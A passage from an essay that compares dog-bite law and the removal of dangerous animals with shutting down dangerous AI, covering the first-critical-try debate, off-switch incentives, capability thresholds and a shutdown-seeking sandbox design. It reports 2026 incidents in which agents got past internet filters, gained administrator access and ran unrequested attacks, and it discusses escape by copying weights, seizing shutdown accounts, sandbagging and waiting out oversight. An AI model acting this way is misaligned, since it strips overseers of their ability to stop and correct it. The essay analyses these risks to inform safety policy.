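Gruetzemacher suggests preparing in advance so that some removals that would otherwise be impossible become possible, though extremely disruptive. For example, power stations could have physical shutdown controls that only people can operate, and autonomous machines could require secure authorisation built into their hardware. He also wants more resilient supplies of food, medicine and electricity, so that a shutdown would do less harm. This last proposal is probably the easiest to justify, because it would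 also help during a storm or an ordinary cyberattack. His suggestion that such preparations would deter an AI system from trying to take control is more speculative, because it assumes that the system would weigh its chances and believe that people would use the measures.

If thousands of people had already downloaded a dangerous model, finding and erasing every copy would be impossible in practice. Governments might still be able to stop most copies from running if the model needed specialised chips. Barnett warns that they would have to monitor even small clusters of those chips, which would be much harder than restricting the large clusters used for training. If the model could run on an ordinary home computer, they would have to monitor home computers too.

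## When the first dangerous act cannot be undone

Most of the measures described so far begin after an animal or an AI system has done harm. Waiting for a dog's first bite is usually an acceptable risk. Janis Bradley reports that 99% of the dog bites that American emergency rooms treat are in the mildest of six injury classes, from which people recover quickly with no lasting impairment. But if an AI system's first dangerous act killed thousands of people, or let it escape its developer's control, removing the system afterwards would achieve much less.

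### The one-bite rule

The "one-bite rule" determines when a dog's owner has to pay for an injury. People often misread it as allowing every dog to bite once without consequences.

On New Year's Eve 1998, a family dog named Cecil bit a 12-year-old guest, Matthew Collier, in the face. Cecil's owner had him on a leash and had invited the boy to let the dog smell him. Matthew's mother sued and lost. *Collier v Zambito* (2004), decided by the New York Court of Appeals, held that if a victim proves an owner knew, or should have known, of an animal's "vicious propensities", the owner must pay for the resulting harm, however careful the owner was. A previous bite is the most obvious proof, but evidence that a dog had growled, snapped or bared its teeth can also be enough for a trial. Cecil had only barked and run around, and his owners had shut him in the kitchen when visitors came because of the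 barking. Two dissenting judges thought a jury should decide whether the family had really been worried about the dog.

The rule doesn't determine what happens to the dog. In New York, that is decided at a separate hearing, like the one that ended in the order to kill Wally.

Favre (2004) explains in *Detailed Discussion of Dog Bite Laws* that lawmakers thought it unfair to hold owners liable without some notice of the danger, because notice gives owners a chance to control it. The dog does not have to mean harm, so an owner can be liable for a playful Great Dane that is known to jump on people.

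In 2006 the New York court ruled against a carpenter who was attacked by a breeding bull while repairing a dairy barn. He argued that breeding bulls are generally dangerous, but the court required the owner to have knowledge about the particular bull. It abandoned part of that position in *Flanders v. Goodfellow* (2025), a case about a dog that bit a postal carrier. Victims can now also sue an owner for ordinary carelessness. The court also let the carrier's original claim go to trial, because two other postal workers had sworn that the dog used to snarl and slam itself against the windows when they made deliveries.

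Dog Bite Law, a website that publishes model laws, complains that under the old rule an owner could replace one biting dog with another indefinitely and never pay. This is an exaggeration, since a bite is not the only proof that an owner knew a dog was dangerous, but the problem would be real for AI. If a developer were liable only for dangers it knew about in that particular model, it could retire each faulty model and start again with one that had no record. A sensible rule would also consider what the developer had learned from its earlier models.

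### Rules that apply before anyone is hurt

Even for dogs, many places now hold owners liable without requiring that they knew the animal was dangerous. California's Civil Code makes owners liable for a bite regardless of the dog's history or what they knew about it. Favre listed 33 states and the District of Columbia as having this kind of strict liability, meaning liability without fault. The list is old and somewhat too broad, since it includes New York.

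In England and Wales, the *Animals Act 1971* makes keepers of most domestic animals liable only if they knew of the animal's dangerous characteristics, but it does not require this knowledge for a "dangerous species". A species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and either its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or any damage they cause is likely to be severe. Under the second condition, a keeper cannot escape liability by showing that an attack was unlikely.

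Strict liability encourages owners to be careful, but it applies only after an injury. It also depends on the owner having money. Favre points out that an owner with no assets is effectively "judgment proof". An AI developer would be in much the same position if its system did more damage than the company was worth.

Legislators have therefore restricted who may keep some animals. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, in *Registration closed at 11:59 p.m. on June 18, 2023*, describes a federal law of December 2022 that bans private individuals from breeding or possessing lions, tigers and other big cats, whether or not a particular animal has hurt anyone. Licensed exhibitors, qualifying sanctuaries and some public bodies are exempt. Existing owners could keep their animals if they registered them in time, but they could not breed them, buy more or let the public touch them.

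House Natural Resources Committee Democrats' *Big Cat Public Safety Act* (2022), a fact sheet in favour of the bill, cites the escape of 56 exotic animals from a private home in Zanesville, Ohio, in 2011. There were no serious human injuries, but 49 of the animals were shot. Removal protected the public, but a ban on keeping the animals would have avoided both the danger and the shooting.

### How much harm removal can prevent

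Let *H* be the harm done by the first dangerous act alone, *R* the later harm to expect if nobody removes the animal or system, and *s* the chance that removal succeeds. Removal after the first act comes too late to affect *H*. On average it prevents *sR* out of a total of *H* + *R*, so the share of all the harm that it prevents is

sR / (H + R)

Suppose a dog's first bite does 1 unit of harm and its later bites would do 2 more. Assuming removal always succeeds, killing the dog after the first bite prevents two thirds of the total harm. If the first act instead does 1,000 units of harm and later acts would still do 2, removal after the first act prevents only about 0.2% of the total.

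| Case | H | R | s | Share of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog that would bite again | 1 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 100 dogs that bite once, 25 of which would bite again | 100 | 25 | 1 | 20% |
| A catastrophic first act | 1,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.2% |
| A minor first act that lets an AI system escape | 1 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 5% |

The second row uses the repeat-bite rate from Multnomah County before its new rules. The other figures are invented.

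Removal prevents little harm in the cases in the last two rows, but for different reasons. When the first act is catastrophic, most of the harm happens before anyone responds, so a faster or more reliable shutdown makes almost no difference. People have to prevent the act or limit how much damage it can do, for example by never giving the system access to the equipment it would need.

If a model escapes by copying its weights to unknown computers, the immediate damage might be only a few hours of stolen computing time, but the chance of removing every copy then falls towards zero, and the later harm could be very large. Raising *s* from 0.05 to 0.5 would increase the share of harm prevented from 5% to about 50%. An AI system could also lower *s* without copying itself elsewhere, by taking over the accounts its developer would use to stop it.

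Removal before the first dangerous act makes the most difference when *H* is large. If it is certain to succeed and comes early enough, it prevents all the harm. This raises the share of harm prevented from 67% to 100% for the dog that would bite again, and from 0.2% to 100% for the catastrophic act.

### The argument about the first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI system capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. Engineers normally improve a design by seeing how it fails, but nobody would survive to learn from this failure. In the formula, *R* is zero because the first act has already done all the possible harm.

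Yudkowsky accepts that researchers can learn from weaker systems, where they can make mistakes safely. He objects that whatever works on those systems then has to work under conditions nobody has been able to test. He also expects some problems to appear only in systems that are already dangerous. A weak system that tried to deceive its developers might do it badly and get caught, whereas a strong one might behave well until nobody could stop it.

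In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine told to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off-switch, because it will fail at the task if somebody switches it off on the way. Conitzer (2026) quotes this argument in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* and infers that developers who plan to shut a system down once they see that it is dangerously capable may find that it can already prevent the shutdown. In that case *s* would fall to zero before the system had harmed anyone.

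The argument doesn't require a machine to fear death. Conitzer mentions experiments in which AI agents rewarded for exploring learned to avoid dying in video games, only because dying sent them back to the start, which had become too familiar to be interesting. This is very different from an AI system disabling a data centre's controls, but it shows how avoiding an interruption can follow from another goal.

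Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that people have to get a critical try right, but not that this makes experiments and earlier failures much less useful. Researchers can create small versions of alignment failures, try to correct them and see which methods work. He also thinks that weaker but still dangerous or useful systems would very likely come before one able to overpower humanity. He does not find this entirely reassuring, because he thinks people might not agree about the danger until it was serious, and might respond badly even then.

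Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how well lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. The retraining experiments by Chen and colleagues give Christiano some support, since their corrections also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But none of those models could have overpowered anyone, so the experiments did not test the step that worries Yudkowsky.

### What the incidents of 2026 taught developers

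The incidents of 2026 were bounded failures, the kind Christiano expects people to learn from, and developers did respond. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

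On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed American government websites.

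OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). This is close to removing a dangerous animal before it has bitten anyone. OpenAI gave up a valuable product because of how it behaved in tests, which is better than many people would have predicted after the company let a suspicious test continue in June.

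These responses are good evidence that bounded failures can change what developers do, but weaker evidence that developers learn enough from them. In September, an agent again got around the limits on its internet access, two months after the attack on Hugging Face and after a pause to strengthen controls.

Conitzer's worry about shutdown has not come true so far. Some of the agents in July gained administrator access, but OpenAI still stopped them once it tried.

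The incidents also can't show how often a smaller act would come before a grave one. Estimating that would require looking at what preceded a number of grave acts, and so far there have been many small failures but no catastrophe. Even dogs do not always give a warning that people recognise. Luna bit two people before her last attack, but nobody in Cecil's case knew of any earlier threat.

Some dangers may be especially unlikely to come with a useful warning. An agent that breaks into computers will probably break into a few unimportant ones first, but an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon might give no public sign of trouble until the weapon works. And if a system understood that people remove models after small failures, it would have a reason to avoid them until it could no longer be removed. A year without incidents could then mean either that the system was safe or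 that it was waiting.

### How many false alarms would early removal cause?

If waiting for the first dangerous act is too risky, people have to act on warning signs. With dogs, researchers can estimate how many harmless animals this would affect. Bradley uses two studies that Guy and colleagues published in 2001. In the first, 41% of dogs had growled, snarled or snapped at a person they knew, and 15% had bitten someone. In the second, fewer than 10% of bites caused an injury. Bradley estimates from these figures that about 1.5% of dogs injure somebody.

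| Rule, applied to 1,000 dogs | Dogs removed | Dogs that would injure somebody | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every dog that growls, snarls or snaps | 410 | 15 | 395 (96%) |
| Remove every dog that bites | 150 | 15 | 135 (90%) |
| Remove every dog that injures somebody | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Euthanizing every dog that threatens someone would kill about 27 dogs for each one that would have injured somebody, assuming every dangerous dog threatens someone first. Euthanizing only dogs that have already injured someone has no false alarms, but it prevents no first injuries. Euthanizing every dog that bites is in between, because it prevents an injury only if a harmless bite comes first.

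Bradley writes that at least 93% of the dogs caught by the first rule would never injure anyone. Her figures give 96.3%, so her statement is correct but loose. The 1.5% is a more serious problem, because she gets it by multiplying a share of dogs by a share of bites, and a dog that bites several times has several chances to injure somebody. If each biting dog bit three times, and each bite had an independent 10% chance of causing an injury, about 27% of the biting dogs would injure someone. That is about 4% of all dogs, and the share of false alarms would fall to 90%. Her conclusion still holds, but her figures make it look more precise than it is.

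The first rule would be absurd if applied to the whole United States. Bradley estimates that the country has at least 70 million dogs, so the rule would condemn about 29 million of them. Yet only about 27 dogs a year, or one in 2.6 million, are involved in a fatal attack. With one animal control officer for every 5,900 dogs, each officer would have to deal with about 2,400 condemned dogs. Choosing dogs by breed is not much better. Bradley cites a calculation that a city would have to remove 100,000 dogs of a targeted breed to be sure of preventing one hospital admission, even if that breed did bite more often.

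It can still be reasonable to act on an uncertain sign when there is no time to investigate. Bahadur and Rodriguez (2026), in *The No Bite Rule*, imagine a grandfather walking with his three-year-old granddaughter when a 90-pound dog breaks loose and charges at them. The person chasing it shouts that it is friendly. The grandfather can't tell whether that is true, and shoots the dog when it is about eight feet away. Bahadur and Rodriguez argue that the law should protect him even if he was mistaken, because a right of self-defence that begins only after a bite is not worth much. They apply this to dogs physically able to kill or gravely injure an unarmed person.

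Nobody should have to wait for a dog to bite before acting, but a rule that allows killing dogs before they bite would also kill friendly ones, and a bullet can hit a bystander. A leash can protect a child without harming the dog. So can many other precautions that apply to every animal, and they don't require anyone to predict which one will attack.

A study of 256 fatal dog attacks in the United States, which Bradley also describes, suggests precautions of this kind. In 87% of the cases no able-bodied person was there to intervene, and in 85% the victim had no familiar relationship with the dog. Four or more such factors were present in about 80% of cases. The study had no comparison group of dogs that lived in the same conditions and killed nobody, so it can't show how much each factor raises the risk. But supervising a child around a strange dog takes so little effort that the evidence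 doesn't need to be very strong to justify it.

### Can a test pick out the dangerous dogs?

Animal shelters have often used temperament tests to try to assess dogs more accurately than by counting growls. In a typical test, somebody approaches the dog, handles it, takes away its food, and perhaps introduces it to a stranger or another dog. Shelters have used the results to decide which dogs to offer for adoption and which to kill.

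*Aggressive behavior in adopted dogs that passed a temperament test* (Christensen and colleagues, 2007) reported that about 41% of the dogs had lunged, growled, snapped or bitten in their new homes. That is close to the share of ordinary pet dogs that had threatened somebody in the study by Guy and colleagues. The test had evidently not selected dogs that never threaten anyone. It may still have excluded some that would have done much worse, but a follow-up of only the dogs that passed cannot show whether it did.

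Patronek and Bradley (2016) make the opposite complaint in *No better than flipping a coin*. They argue that many of the dogs that fail would not have been a problem in a home, because serious aggression is too rare for the tests to predict. Suppose 10,000 dogs take a test and 150 of them (the 1.5% from before) would injure somebody. Suppose also that the test catches 80% of the dangerous dogs and wrongly fails 10% of the others, which would be very accurate for a half-hour test in a noisy shelter. It would fail 120 dangerous dogs and 985 harmless ones, so only 11% of the dogs that fail would be dangerous, and 30 dangerous dogs would still pass.

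The test would have to wrongly fail no more than about 1.2% of harmless dogs for even half of the dogs that fail it to be dangerous. Probably no shelter test is that accurate. A shelter therefore has good reason not to kill a dog over one failed test, but it could still use the result to choose an experienced owner or ask for a second assessment.

### Capability thresholds and tests before release

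An AI developer can test what a model tends to do, with the equivalent of an animal's temperament test. It can also test what the model could do if it tried. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said in advance it will apply stronger safeguards or hold the model back. The ban on private tigers is similar because it depends on what tigers can do, not on any one tiger's temperament.

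In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber abilities, the highest level in its safety framework. It restricted Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026), and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the announcement. Crossing the threshold therefore led to something like a licence and a strong enclosure for a dangerous animal, rather than removal.

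A threshold based on a model's abilities avoids the hardest part of predicting behaviour, which is deciding whether the model would misuse them. It therefore also restricts models that never would. It can miss a dangerous model if testers underestimate its abilities, perhaps because they gave it poor tools or because it deliberately underperformed. A developer that sets its own threshold can also change what it does when a model crosses it. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

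Behavioural tests can add information that a threshold leaves out. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in a simulated network with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). These percentages do not predict how often the public version would do this to a real company. But a fault that appears in more than a quarter of runs is much easier to find than the 1.5% of dogs that injure someone. Faults are harder to find if they are very rare or appear only when a model detects no sign of a test.

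Early action should also be more practical for AI than for dogs, because there are far fewer models to check. Bradley draws a comparison with deaths in grain bins, which American safety rules reduced substantially. She thinks the rules worked because the sites were relatively few and easy for inspectors to visit, and the dangerous conditions were easy to recognise. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so inspectors could visit them too, but the danger is still difficult to recognise.

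As with suspending a model, holding one back for more tests is worthwhile if this is expected to prevent more harm than it causes. Suppose a month of extra testing causes 30 units of harm per model, and one new model in 1,000 would do 1,000,000 units of harm if released. If the testing catches half of the dangerous models, it prevents an average of 500 units per model tested. If a dangerous model would do only 10,000 units of harm, the testing would prevent an average of 5 and would not be worthwhile. It can be right to delay many harmless AI models but wrong to kill many harmless dogs, because a dangerous model could do much more harm than a dangerous dog, and a delayed model can still be released a month later.

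### A model that wants to be shut down

Conitzer discusses a way to make removal automatic when a model becomes too capable. Developers would give the model the main goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of being helpful if it could not achieve that. They would run it inside two nested sandboxes, with a shutdown button between them. The inner sandbox would be weak enough that any worrying ability would let the model escape it, and the outer one would be as strong as possible.

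For example, the developers could set up a public website and arrange for the model to shut down as soon as anyone visited the site. If the model ever gained unrestricted internet access, visiting the site would be the quickest way to achieve its goal, and the visit would shut it down before it did anything else. A model that couldn't reach the site would have to answer people's questions instead. This would avoid the problem Russell describes, because the model would have no reason to protect itself from being switched off.

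Conitzer acknowledges that the idea might not work. The model could pursue its own shutdown in a destructive way, or first create other AI systems to make sure it stayed off. Current training methods also can't reliably give a model exactly one main goal. The developers would have to think of every dangerous ability in advance and provide a way to shut down for each. People might also come to depend on a model that worked well for years before it found the button and shut itself down.

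The developers might also be a problem, because after the model shut itself down, they would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the model so it could continue its work. If they did this without finding out how it had got out, the first shutdown would have achieved nothing. OpenAI did something similar in July when it repaired a server and restarted testing too soon.
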